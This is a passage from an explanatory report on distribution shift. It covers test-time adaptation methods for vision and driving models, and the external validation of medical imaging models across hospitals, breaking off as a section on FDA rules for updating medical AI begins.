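In the extreme case, called collapse, a model can reach the lowest possible average entropy, zero, by labelling every image "post" with a probability of 1. *Active Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) recorded a network moving towards collapse. The experiment took a network trained on the photographs in PACS and ran Tent with ten update steps on paintings, then cartoons, then sketches. After each stage, the researchers measured accuracy (%) on all four kinds of image.

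| Test images | Before adaptation | After paintings | After cartoons | After sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 99.7 | 95.5 | 87.4 | 62.6 |
| Paintings | 59.4 | 64.9 | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Cartoons | 28.0 | 55.9 | 56.7 | 40.6 |
| Sketches | 42.9 | 37.0 | 26.3 | 13.6 |

The first stage doubled accuracy on cartoons that the network had not yet processed. By the end, accuracy on sketches was slightly below the 14.3% expected from guessing among the seven classes, even though the network had just adapted to sketches. It had also lost much of its accuracy on photographs. Sun and colleagues had argued that forgetting the training domain does no harm because that domain is no longer relevant. This holds on a test set with one kind of damage, but a car that leaves a fog bank has to recognize objects in clear weather again.

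### Filters, averaged teachers and resets

According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023), EATA, a successor to Tent, updates the model only on samples with entropy below a threshold, and skips redundant ones. With a threshold of 0.5 nats, an image with predicted class probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would have no influence, while one with 0.9 and 0.1 would. The filter therefore removes uncertain predictions but keeps confident mistakes. EATA also penalizes changes to weights that mattered for the original task, which limits forgetting.

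SAR uses a similar filter. To reduce the damage from one bad batch, it also looks for weights in a flat region of the entropy loss, where small changes to the weights barely alter the loss. It restores the model when adaptation appears to have failed.

CoTTA adapts a model to conditions that keep changing. It trains the model on labels from an averaged teacher, as the self-training methods for road scenes do. At every step, it also resets a random selection of weights to their original values. Errors can still build up, but in fewer weights and for less time. If it reset 1% of the weights at each step, only 37% would go 100 steps without a reset, since 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

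*RDumb* (2023) proposed resetting the whole model to its original state at regular intervals, which its subtitle calls a simple approach that "questions our progress" in the field. Resets limit how far a model can drift, but *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that accuracy drops sharply right after each one. In an hour of fog, a car that resets every ten minutes would lose its adaptation several times while it still needed it. The best interval also differs between streams. The 2026 paper extends the study of long streams from artificial corruptions to shifts such as drawings, and to newer methods with averaged teachers, which in theory should have prevented drift.

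On ACDC's night scenes, continual adaptation has raised a transformer's score by only about 4 points, leaving it far below a frozen foundation model's.

### Realistic streams

Tent's original tests shuffled the images, so each batch held a fair mixture of classes under one kind of damage. A car's camera records frames in order. At 30 frames per second, a batch of 64 frames covers about two seconds and may show the same lorry throughout. The mean and standard deviation of such a batch depend on the lorry as much as on the weather.

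*On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) separates changes in the surroundings over time from the similarity of neighbouring images. *UniTTA* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that varies both, separately for the domain (such as the weather) and the class of object. Each can be balanced or unbalanced, and can arrive at random, in correlated runs or in long continuous blocks. This gives six patterns for each, or 36 streams in total. Methods built for one kind of stream can fail on another. In *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026), LAME, which was designed for correlated streams, did worse than no adaptation in all 240 tests with shuffled images.

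*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), by Hao Zhao, Yuejiang Liu, Alexandre Alahi and Tao Lin, tested methods on shifts other than covariate shift. According to Sreeram and colleagues, it also criticized how much the methods' results depend on the settings and the choice of pretrained model. Tuning is especially hard because a developer without labels from the new domain can't measure which step size works best there. Domain generalization has the same problem.

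### Deadlines

Most published scores also assume that the next batch of images waits until the model has finished adapting. Sreeram and colleagues tested nine methods without this assumption, using a ResNet-50 network on the harshest level of ImageNet-C. On a desktop graphics card, the network alone takes about 39 milliseconds to classify 64 images, while Tent takes 97 milliseconds because it computes gradients after each prediction. In the strictest test, a new batch arrived every 39.9 milliseconds and the system lost any batch it was too slow to process.

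| Method | Accuracy with unlimited time (%) | Batches processed under the deadline (%) | Accuracy over all batches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.2 | 100.0 | 18.2 |
| New μ and σ only (AdaBN) | 31.7 | 97.2 | 30.8 |
| Tent | 42.9 | 41.2 | 16.6 |
| ETA (EATA without its penalty) | 48.4 | 41.0 | 18.7 |
| SAR | 44.1 | 20.6 | 7.8 |
| CMF | 49.1 | 25.1 | 11.5 |

CMF had the highest accuracy with unlimited time, but under the deadline it was less accurate than the unadapted network. The best result under the deadline came from recomputing the normalization statistics, which needs no gradients. That step also accounts for 13.6 of the 24.7 points that Tent gains with unlimited time. When batches arrived at a quarter of the speed, the ranking was almost the same as without time limits, so a manufacturer could reduce the problem by buying four times the computing power.

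The loss in accuracy depends on what happens to the skipped images. *MIRA* follows a protocol by Alfarra and colleagues (2024), in which a fallback model still makes predictions for skipped batches. Under this protocol, Tent's accuracy falls only from 42.7% to 39.0%. MIRA's addition to Tent raises accuracy by 2.3 points without a time limit and by 1 point with one.

Sreeram and colleagues also gave each method a total of one second to adapt and then froze the model. After freezing, Tent and four of the other five gradient-based methods fell to 0.1% accuracy, the same as random guessing among a thousand classes. They failed here because the stored statistics were not yet reliable after so few batches. An engineer who planned to switch adaptation off in an emergency would have to test that switch as carefully as the adaptation.

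### Centaur: adapting the planner

Most of these methods were built for classifiers, but some newer driving systems have no separate classifier to adapt. They use an end-to-end planner, a single network that turns camera images and other sensor data into a path for the car. Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025) adapted such a planner in *Centaur*, and believe they were the first to do so with this kind of uncertainty measure.

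Centaur's base model, Hydra-MDP, scores 8,192 possible paths for properties such as avoiding collisions and making progress, and selects the best. Centaur samples 100 of these paths, sorts them into five groups from sharp left to sharp right, and calculates each group's share of the total score. The entropy of these shares, which Sima and colleagues call cluster entropy, ranges from zero to ln 5 ≈ 1.61. It is high when the planner rates very different directions about equally. Centaur averages the entropy gradients from the four most recent frames and takes one gradient step, which changes only the part of the network that scores paths.

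The tests use recorded drives from the NAVSIM benchmark and simulate what would have happened over the next four seconds if the car had followed its planned path. The score, from 0 to 100, is the product of the results for avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable area, multiplied by a weighted average of the results for progress, comfort and avoiding near-collisions. Hydra-MDP scored 90.3, Centaur 92.6 and human drivers 94.8. On the official leaderboard, Centaur averaged 92.1 over three training runs, against 91.3 for an earlier entry that combined three Hydra-MDP models.

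Sima and colleagues compared Centaur with a common industrial safeguard, a fallback layer that replaces a doubtful plan with a cautious one. The fallback lowered the overall score to about 65 because the car hardly moved, though its collision score was slightly higher than Centaur's, at 99.7 against 99.5.

Centaur's gains were larger on navsafe, a set of 229 difficult frames that the team selected from the same recordings. The score in bad weather rose from 35.7 to 60.2, but a variant with another entropy measure reached 64.4, and a simpler camera-only planner without adaptation reached 62.8. In the eleven scenes where the car had to yield, for example to pedestrians, the score fell from 71.6 to 59.3. To select the frames, the team first ranked clips by Hydra-MDP's performance. If most of the frames came from the clips where Hydra-MDP did worst, any different planner would tend to look better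 on the set.

Cluster entropy may be more useful as an alarm. Sima and colleagues counted a frame as a failure if the planner's score was zero, and raised an alarm when the entropy exceeded 0.8. The alarm caught 62.8% of failures and classified 73.6% of all frames correctly. A system with no alarm would get 84.4% right, because failures are rare. At these rates, 1,000 frames would contain 156 failures, and the alarm would sound for 98 of them and for about 206 harmless frames. But if 15.6% of frames scored zero, the average score could not exceed 84.4, and Hydra-MDP's is 90.3, so the alarm test must have used different frames or counted failures differently.

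An alarm based on entropy also conflicts with a method that lowers entropy. If the car measures uncertainty after the update, a planner that has become confident in the wrong path will look safe, so the alarm has to use the scores from before the update.

On a data-centre graphics card, Hydra-MDP takes 244 milliseconds per frame, and a close variant of Centaur takes 312. At 65 mph, a car travels about 2 metres in the extra time. Sima and colleagues propose running the gradient computation on separate hardware, since it uses only past frames, but the car would have to carry that hardware. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) describes a driving model that retrieves guidance from a memory instead of updating its weights. Developers can extend the memory without retraining the model.

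### Adapting perception and planning together

Fang, Cui and colleagues at Tongji University and Nanyang Technological University tested adaptation on more systems and more kinds of shift in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026). Their method combines two measures. The first is the entropy of the network's object detections, as in Tent. The second is a loss equal to the squared distance between the car's current position and where the network had planned, a moment ago, for it to be now.

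To limit each update, the program keeps a moving average of the adapted parameters and doesn't let any parameter move more than 0.005 away from it. It then recomputes the past plan with the changed parameters, and undoes the update unless the plan has moved closer to the car's true position. The paper gives the average share of a network's parameters changed as 0.11%, but its table of parameter counts is in parts per thousand, so the correct figure is about 0.01%. On a data-centre graphics card, the update takes 20 milliseconds per frame on average, and 47 for UniAD, the largest of the six networks.

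The table gives UniAD's results on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives. The distance is the average gap between the planned and recorded positions up to three seconds ahead. On clean images it is 0.94 metres, and the plans collide with something 0.29% of the time.

| Disturbance | Distance before (m) | Distance after (m) | Collisions before (%) | Collisions after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy image noise | 1.38 | 1.25 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
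| Fog | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Snow | 1.18 | 1.13 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Brightness | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Position errors and motion blur | 1.68 | 1.25 | 1.30 | 0.32 |

All of the weather in the study is simulated, and the only natural shift is a change of city. A network trained only on data from Boston drove worse in three districts of Singapore, and adaptation recovered 10% to 36% of the lost accuracy in distance.

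Fang and colleagues report that under heavy noise the method recovers an average of 36.4% of the lost accuracy across the six networks. The average falls to 24.7% without one network that recovered 94.8%, whose error the noise had increased by only 2 centimetres. The method still beats earlier ones on the same network. With its original entropy loss, Tent recovered 2.3% of UniAD's lost distance accuracy and removed 1.5% of the added collisions. With both new measures, Tent's figures rose to 15.6% and 10.5%, compared with 29.5% and 34.8% for the full method. Most of Tent's improvement therefore comes from checking the car's motion.

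That check has a weakness on recorded drives, where a human driver was steering. The car's next position is then an example of good driving, which the network learns to copy one step late. But a car that drives itself goes roughly where its network sends it. If the network plans a path into a ditch and the car follows it accurately, the distance between plan and position is close to zero, and the check misses the error.

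Tests in which the network controls the car are therefore more informative. Fang and colleagues ran five other driving models on ten routes in the Bench2Drive simulator. On clean images, 18 of the 50 runs had a collision. Heavy noise raised this to 33, and adaptation reduced it to 28. Adaptation did not reduce collisions for two of the five models. The sample is small, and for models with several configurations, the researchers reported the one with the best driving score after adaptation, which makes the method look better than it would with settings fixed in advance.

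The check also depends on knowing the car's position and heading. Adaptation recovered 57.5% of UniAD's lost accuracy in distance when the errors were about 1 metre and 2 degrees, but none of it when they were 4 metres and 10 degrees.

The researchers reset the parameters at the end of every scene, and their analysis of adaptation over time stops at 35 frames. The safeguard is weakest on longer drives. The limit of 0.005 applies to the distance from the moving average, which itself moves a fifth of the way towards the adapted parameters at each frame. The average can therefore drift by up to 0.001 per frame, or by 1 over 1,000 frames. The scales in a normalization layer start at 1 before training, so in principle this drift is enough to reduce a channel's signal to zero or double it.

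### From simulator to road

The Centaur paper and the paper by Fang and colleagues both describe research prototypes, and neither reports a test on a physical car. The Tesla updates that NHTSA has examined, by contrast, were releases that the company built and sent out. A model that updates ten times a second goes through 36,000 sets of parameters in an hour, and a manufacturer could not validate each one as ISO/PAS 8800 requires for a retrained model.

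Engineers could argue that they validate the update procedure and the range of parameters it can reach, rather than each version of the model. This requires a fixed range, which they could set by limiting how far parameters may move from their released values. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) warns that adaptation may amplify a model's existing biases or make it collapse when the mix of classes changes severely. It recommends monitoring before anyone uses such systems in health care or autonomous navigation.

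### Test-time training in language models

Test-time training has also spread to problems without distribution shift. Sima and colleagues list its use in language models that process long texts, and they place it beside reasoning models, which do more computation before answering a question. Yu Sun, the first author of the 2019 paper, later worked with colleagues on network layers that store earlier text in the weights of a small inner network. These layers take a gradient step on a self-supervised loss for each new piece of text, so the memory stays the same size however long the text is. Sun and Xiaolong Wang, who also co-wrote the 2019 paper, were co-authors of *One-Minute Video Generation with Test-Time Training* (2025).

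Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied the idea to ARC, a set of puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Before answering each puzzle, the system briefly trains a language model on that puzzle's pairs and on altered copies of them.

The method suits ARC puzzles better than driving in fog. Each puzzle's example pairs include the correct answers, so a lower loss means that the model has learned something true about the puzzle, and the system can discard the changed weights after each puzzle. A car gets no correct answers as it drives, and its conditions change without a clear point at which to reset the weights. The work on language and puzzles is meant to improve capability, and a gain there is little evidence that the same technique will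 keep a car's vision model reliable in snow.

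## Medical imaging models that fail at a new hospital

A medical imaging model often faces its largest change in conditions all at once, when it is installed at a hospital that supplied none of its training data. Researchers check for the resulting loss of accuracy by external validation, which means testing the model on patients from such a hospital.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the same type of neural network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from NIH, from Mount Sinai, or from both. They tested each version on new patients from those two hospitals and on the Indiana X-rays, which they had not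 used in training.

They measured performance by the AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a model that ranks every such pair correctly has an AUC of 1. Computing the AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold above which a score counts as pneumonia.

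| Training data | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC at both, pooled | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained at one hospital did worse at the other. The network trained on data from both hospitals (third row) scored 0.931 on their pooled patients but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the same patients when each hospital was scored separately.

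Of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 34.2% were labelled as pneumonia, against 1.2% of those from NIH. At these rates, about 92% of the pneumonia X-rays in the pooled test set come from Mount Sinai, but only about 20% of the X-rays without pneumonia do. A program that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would therefore have an AUC of about 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.92 − 0.20) = 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a program and measured an AUC of 0.861.

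The network trained on pooled data had the highest AUC of the three networks in Indiana, but a developer who had only the pooled test set would have expected 0.93 there instead of 0.82. The Indiana figure is imprecise because only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays there showed pneumonia. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

### How a hospital's mark becomes a shortcut

A network can use the difference between hospitals only if it can tell them apart. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left or right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the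 hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suspect the other clues were small differences in how hospitals take, process and compress images.

Shortcut learning is a network's tendency to rely on a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to what it is supposed to recognise. Here the feature is the hospital, and Bayes' rule shows how much it helps prediction. The odds that a patient has pneumonia equal the odds among that hospital's patients multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the lungs. The odds among patients are 0.342/0.658 = 0.52 at Mount Sinai and 0.012/0.988 = 0.012 at NIH, so they are about 43 times as high at Mount Sinai. If an X-ray shows a shadow that is five times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without, the probability of pneumonia is about 72% at Mount Sinai and 6% at NIH.

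This reasoning is correct for other patients from the same two hospitals, so it improves the network's results both in training and on an internal test. It has no basis in Indiana, where an X-ray that happens to resemble Mount Sinai's images gets a higher score than one that resembles NIH's, whatever the lungs look like. This lowers the AUC because the network raises some Indiana scores more than others. Raising them all by the same amount would not change the ranking of patients or the AUC.

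To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall rate of pneumonia was 5% in every set, and only the share of cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
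| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on the hospitals it was trained on and, generally, the worse it did in Indiana. When the training hospitals had equal rates of the diagnosis, the network's scores on those hospitals and in Indiana were nearly the same. The confidence intervals for Indiana overlap, but the direction is the same in all four sets with unequal rates.

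Training a model for a single hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could perfectly distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common among the ward patients (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could use the department to help predict the diagnosis. The researchers later found that the two departments used scanners from different makers, and that one maker's scanners stored images with black and white reversed.

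External validation will not reveal some shortcuts because they exist in every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube in the chest, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a tube. A network that has learned to detect tubes would score well at any hospital that treats the condition, but it would miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

### Stains, scan settings and patients

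Scanners and their software are one source of shift between hospitals. In pathology, staining is another, because laboratories differ in how they colour the thin slices of tissue that pathologists examine under a microscope. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying naturally occurring shifts, cites earlier work that found staining to be the main source of variation between hospitals in similar data.

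One of its datasets, Camelyon17, comes from five hospitals that examined lymph nodes for the spread of breast cancer. The task is to decide whether the centre of a small square of tissue contains any tumour. Half of the squares do, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), developers train on 302,436 squares from three hospitals and test on 85,054 from a fourth. The fifth hospital supplies a further test set of 34,904.

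*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) trained a standard network on images from the three hospitals, using the benchmark's usual training method. The network correctly classified 96.6% of held-out squares from those hospitals, but only 78.7% and 67.3% of squares from the other two. Its error rate at the worse of these two was almost ten times as high as at the training hospitals.

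The formula for independent images gives a standard error below 0.2 points on the 85,054 test squares. This understates the uncertainty about other slides from that hospital, because the squares were cut from only ten slides and all the squares on one slide share the same stain. The result describes those ten slides well but is a much less reliable guide to performance on the hospital's other slides.

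Scan settings can also differ between hospitals that own the same machine. A CT scanner images the body as a stack of slices, and each hospital chooses how thick they are. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Soliman (2026) averaged neighbouring slices in 21 lung scans to imitate thicker ones. The scans contained 126 nodules, small lumps that may be cancer. A public detection network found 45.2% of the nodules in the original scans and 26.2% in simulated slices 5 millimetres thick. A nodule 3 millimetres deep fills at most three fifths of such a slice, so it keeps at most three fifths of its contrast. Adding noise to imitate a lower radiation dose lowered the detection rate by only about 4 percentage points.

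The sample is tiny and comes from the same collection as the network's training data, so this is not full external validation. One advantage over comparing hospitals is that the patients stay the same while the setting changes.

The patients also differed between hospitals. Their average age was 63 at Mount Sinai and 47 at NIH. Most Mount Sinai X-rays were taken with portable machines and showed inpatients too unstable to be moved, whereas the Indiana patients were all outpatients. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai X-rays also used a looser definition of pneumonia than the other two sites, counting a case as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Some of the gap between hospitals is therefore concept shift, which changing the images would not fix.

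### The same accuracy where disease is rare

A smaller share of a model's alarms are correct where disease is rarer, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same (see the pneumonia detector in the label shift example). Sensitivity is the share of ill people a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears.

When a model's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, half of its positive results are correct at a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease. At a screening centre where 1% have it, the model flags 9 people who are ill and 99 who are healthy for every 1,000 screened, so only about 8% of its positive results are correct.

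In general, with sensitivity s, specificity c and disease frequency π, the chance is

sπ / [sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)].

At the screening centre, about eleven out of twelve of the model's alarms would be false, which would mislead a radiologist who had learned at the hospital to take them seriously. To bring the share of correct alarms back to 50%, the developers would have to raise the specificity from 90% to about 99.1% without losing any sensitivity.

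An AUC does not show this, because it measures how well a model ranks ill patients above healthy ones, regardless of how many there are of each. In the pneumonia study, Zech and colleagues set each network's threshold separately for every test site to catch at least 95% of the cases. The network trained at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 there and 0.756 in Indiana, a difference that could be due to chance. At Mount Sinai, 48% of the patients it flagged had pneumonia, compared with 1.1% in Indiana. The Indiana figure is about what picking patients at random would give, because the network also flagged 91% of the healthy patients there.

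### Eye screening in Thai clinics

These results all come from stored images. Google's trial of an eye-screening system in Thailand showed that other problems can arise when a clinic takes the images during screening. The system looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Thailand has about 1,500 ophthalmologists, including 200 retinal specialists, for about 4.5 million people with diabetes.

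Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. Before the system was introduced, a nurse photographed the patient's retina, made a first assessment and sent the picture to an ophthalmologist. The study found that nurses varied in how well they could judge the photographs, so software could help with this task.

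The system graded only photographs above a certain quality, which the clinics often could not produce. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, a trade report on the study, describes how poor lighting led to ungradable images and how slow internet connections delayed screening or forced clinics to reschedule it.

By rejecting poor photographs, the system signalled when its answer would be unreliable, which was a goal of the 2016 safety agenda. But rejecting photographs can also leave cases undiagnosed. Suppose 100 patients have the disease, and the system rejects the photographs of 20 and finds 90% of the cases among the other 80, which is 72. It refers the 20 to a specialist in another town, and half of them make the trip. If the specialist diagnoses all ten correctly, the programme finds 82 of the 100 cases. A test on a clean dataset would still report 90%, because that is the system's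 sensitivity on the photographs it accepts.

*Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review, noted that American and European approval rules focused on accuracy and did not require a system to improve patients' outcomes. Beede and colleagues recommended that developers study clinics in this way as well as test accuracy before a wide launch.

In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues then studied the system prospectively in Thailand's national screening programme. Among the 7,651 patients analysed, the system was right in 94.7% of cases, against 93.5% for retina specialists who checked the same photographs, a difference that could be due to chance. The specialists caught 84.8% of the patients who needed a referral, significantly fewer than the system did. The system therefore worked on photographs from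 ordinary clinics. In the study, which Google helped to fund, the researchers still warned that any large programme would have to plan for local conditions and workflows.

### Correcting the scores after a scanner change

A hospital may replace its scanner without the developer of its imaging model hearing about it. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, studied this case for mammograms, the X-rays used in breast cancer screening. A new scanner can push all of a model's scores up or down while barely changing how it ranks patients. The alarm threshold, which the developers chose on the old scanner, is then too low or too high.

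Their correction, Unsupervised Prediction Alignment, needs no diagnoses from the new scanner:

1. The model scores a reference set of images from the old scanner and an alignment set of images from the new one.
2. For each set, the program computes the cumulative distribution F(s), the share of images that score s or less.
3. The program fits a piecewise linear function that turns each score s from the new scanner into the old-scanner score of equal rank: s′ = F_old⁻¹(F_new(s)).
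4. It applies this function to every later score from the new scanner and compares the result with the original threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.40 and 20% of the old scanner's images score above it. On the new scanner, 50% score above it, and the top 20% score above 0.70. The function maps 0.70 to 0.40, so an image that scores 0.55 no longer raises an alarm. The function keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUC cannot change. It also leaves the network's parameters unchanged, unlike the entropy-based methods that adapt a model as it runs.

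Roschewitz and colleagues trained a network mainly on images from one maker's scanners and set its threshold so that sensitivity and specificity were equal. They then tested it on three other makes and reported Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Their correction raised the index from 0.295 to 0.651 on scanner B, used at screening sites in Hungary. If the two rates were equal after the correction, each was about 83%. The index did not improve from its initial values of 0.599 and 0.644 on the other two scanners, both in Britain. Scanner B, the only one with a gain, was also in a different country from the scanners used for most of the training.

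About 250 patients from the new scanner were enough for a good correction, and a busy screening site examines that many within days. In simulations over time, the program refitted the function every week on the previous two weeks of images, separately for each scanner. It kept sensitivity and specificity in balance when a new scanner gradually replaced an old one, and recovered quickly after a software update that made the images sharper. The correction also reduced the calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right) from 0.29 to 0.14, close to the 0.13 measured on the reference scanner.

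The method assumes that disease is about as common among the new images as among the old. A model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 18% of patients at a hospital where 10% are ill. At a second hospital with the same scanner, where 30% are ill, it correctly flags more patients, 34%. The correction would wrongly undo this increase by shifting the scores until only 18% were flagged. Even if all the flagged patients were ill, the model would find only 18 of every 30 cases, so its sensitivity would drop from 90% to 60% at most.

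The remedy for label shift instead assumes that the model's error rates have not changed, so it would estimate from the same 34% that 30% of patients are ill. Both methods use only the model's scores, which are not enough to determine which method is right without knowing whether the scanner or the patients changed. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unclear, and suggest waiting a few days so that staff can check. Their method suits screening because the rate of cancer is known and fairly stable. A manufacturer would still need its regulator's agreement before an approved product could change its own outputs.

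They also tried the method on Camelyon17, where it restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity but hardly changed Youden's index. Without the correction, the index was 0.868 and 0.859 at the two unseen hospitals, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 93% at both because half of the squares contain tumour. The other network, trained on the same three hospitals, had reached 79% and 67%. The two networks have different designs, and their training may have differed in other ways. The drop in accuracy at a new hospital therefore depends partly on the model, and a single network's result on this benchmark is weak evidence of how hard the shift is.

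This work resembles reliability engineering because it starts from a threshold a clinic has already approved, measures missed cancers and false alarms, and includes authors from Kheiron Medical Technologies, which develops AI for breast screening.

### A worse model, or different patients?

A model may score lower at a second hospital because the mix of patients differs, even if nothing is wrong with the model. For example, a detector that finds 95% of large tumours and 60% of small ones has a sensitivity of 88% at a hospital where 80% of tumours are large. If a screening programme at the second hospital catches tumours earlier, so that only 40% are large, the same detector has a sensitivity of 74% there.

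Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, argue that a single score on external data mixes the two effects, and propose a way to separate them. They train an autoencoder, the kind of network SMIRK uses to recognise unfamiliar images, on data from the patients used to develop the model. Patients at the new site count as dissimilar to the original ones if the autoencoder reconstructs their data poorly. The researchers then measure the model's performance separately on similar and dissimilar patients.

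They tried this on a Dutch heart registry, with a model that predicts death after heart valve replacement. In some settings the model performed poorly overall but matched its internal result for some groups of patients. In others it performed acceptably overall but badly for one group. Poor performance on patients similar to those used to develop the model is more worrying, because it suggests a fault that would also matter where the model was developed.

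The registry holds tables of patient data, and images may be harder to divide into familiar and unfamiliar cases. If most regions of an X-ray show which hospital it came from, an autoencoder might classify every image from a new site as unfamiliar because of the scanner, even when the patient is just like the original ones.

The objection is valid for any simple comparison between two hospitals, including the first table in this section. It is weaker against experiments that used the same patients throughout, because differences between patients cannot explain the losses in them. Soliman thickened the slices of the same scans. Roschewitz and colleagues sharpened images from the original scanner, which upset the balance between sensitivity and specificity. Zech and colleagues tested five networks on the same Indiana X-rays, and those trained on unbalanced hospital data did worse than the one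 trained on balanced data.

The objection also doesn't help the hospital that is about to install the detector with 74% sensitivity, which will miss 26% of tumours whichever explanation is right. The explanation does affect the remedy. If the patients differ, the developers need more small tumours in the training data or a warning in the instructions, while a scanner effect may need only a new threshold.

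### How often developers test elsewhere

External validation used to be rare. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of 535 deep learning studies published from 2015 to 2019, found that 77 (14%) had done it. Of the 535 studies, 98% were retrospective, meaning they used images already on file.

In the most recent large count, *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to 1 August 2026 and found 705 separate studies of foundation models adapted to medical images. They could confirm independent external validation in 173 (24.5%), and only 10 (1.4%) reported any evidence on calibration or uncertainty. The two reviews cover different kinds of study, so the rise from 14% to 24.5% is only a rough sign of progress.

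Phuntsho and colleagues also compared ways of adapting the models, from freezing all the pretrained parameters to retraining them all, and found that none was consistently best. On road scenes, a frozen backbone with a small trained module had come close to the best methods, which was easy to see because there was a shared public test for bad-weather driving. Medical imaging has many tasks and few shared tests of this kind.

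External validation is more common in some specialties. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a 2026 review of AI for three-dimensional mammograms, found it in 8 of 13 studies, although 12 of the 13 were retrospective.

Estimates of the typical loss vary. Soliman cites a 2022 review in which 70 of 86 algorithms did worse on external data, about a quarter of them substantially. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (Lundström-Imanov and Günalp, 2026) reviews 78 studies of networks that recognise the standard ultrasound views of a fetus. In the 27 studies with external validation, accuracy fell by a median of 0.064 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the middle half of the losses lay between 0.031 and 0.118. The median loss would take a network from the pooled average accuracy of 0.93 to about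 0.87, nearly doubling its errors. The fetal ultrasound review is a preprint, and no one seems to have repeated its count.

Two meta-analyses found smaller differences between internal and external tests. *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* found a pooled AUC of 0.93 in studies with internal tests and 0.90 in those with external ones, with sensitivities of 89% and 83%. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, a 2026 analysis of networks that detect macular degeneration, another disease of the retina, found practically no difference, with a pooled sensitivity of 91% in studies with external validation and 90% in those without. Both analyses compare different models in different studies, so neither measures how much any one model's performance dropped at a new site. Developers may also be less willing to publish a model that failed elsewhere.

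There is even less evidence on whether models' confidence matches their accuracy. In fetal ultrasound, 19 of the 78 studies reported calibration, and the median calibration error was 0.08 on internal tests and 0.17 after a change such as a different make of scanner. A model that was overconfident by 8 percentage points on internal tests might thus be overconfident by 17 after such a change. Calibration is probably reported less often in the field as a whole, because Lundström-Imanov and Günalp included only studies that dealt with uncertainty or with explaining a model's predictions. Twelve of the 78 studies concerned devices that regulators had cleared, and only four of the twelve had published the calibration and related results that the intended use required.

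## The FDA's rules for updating medical AI

When a new scanner shifts a detector's scores, the hospital usually cannot correct the software, and the manufacturer may need a regulator's permission to correct it. In the United States that regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, including software that analyses medical images, before they go on sale. Since the end of 2022 the FDA has had the legal power to authorise certain future changes to a device at the same time as the device itself.

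### Why the model stays locked

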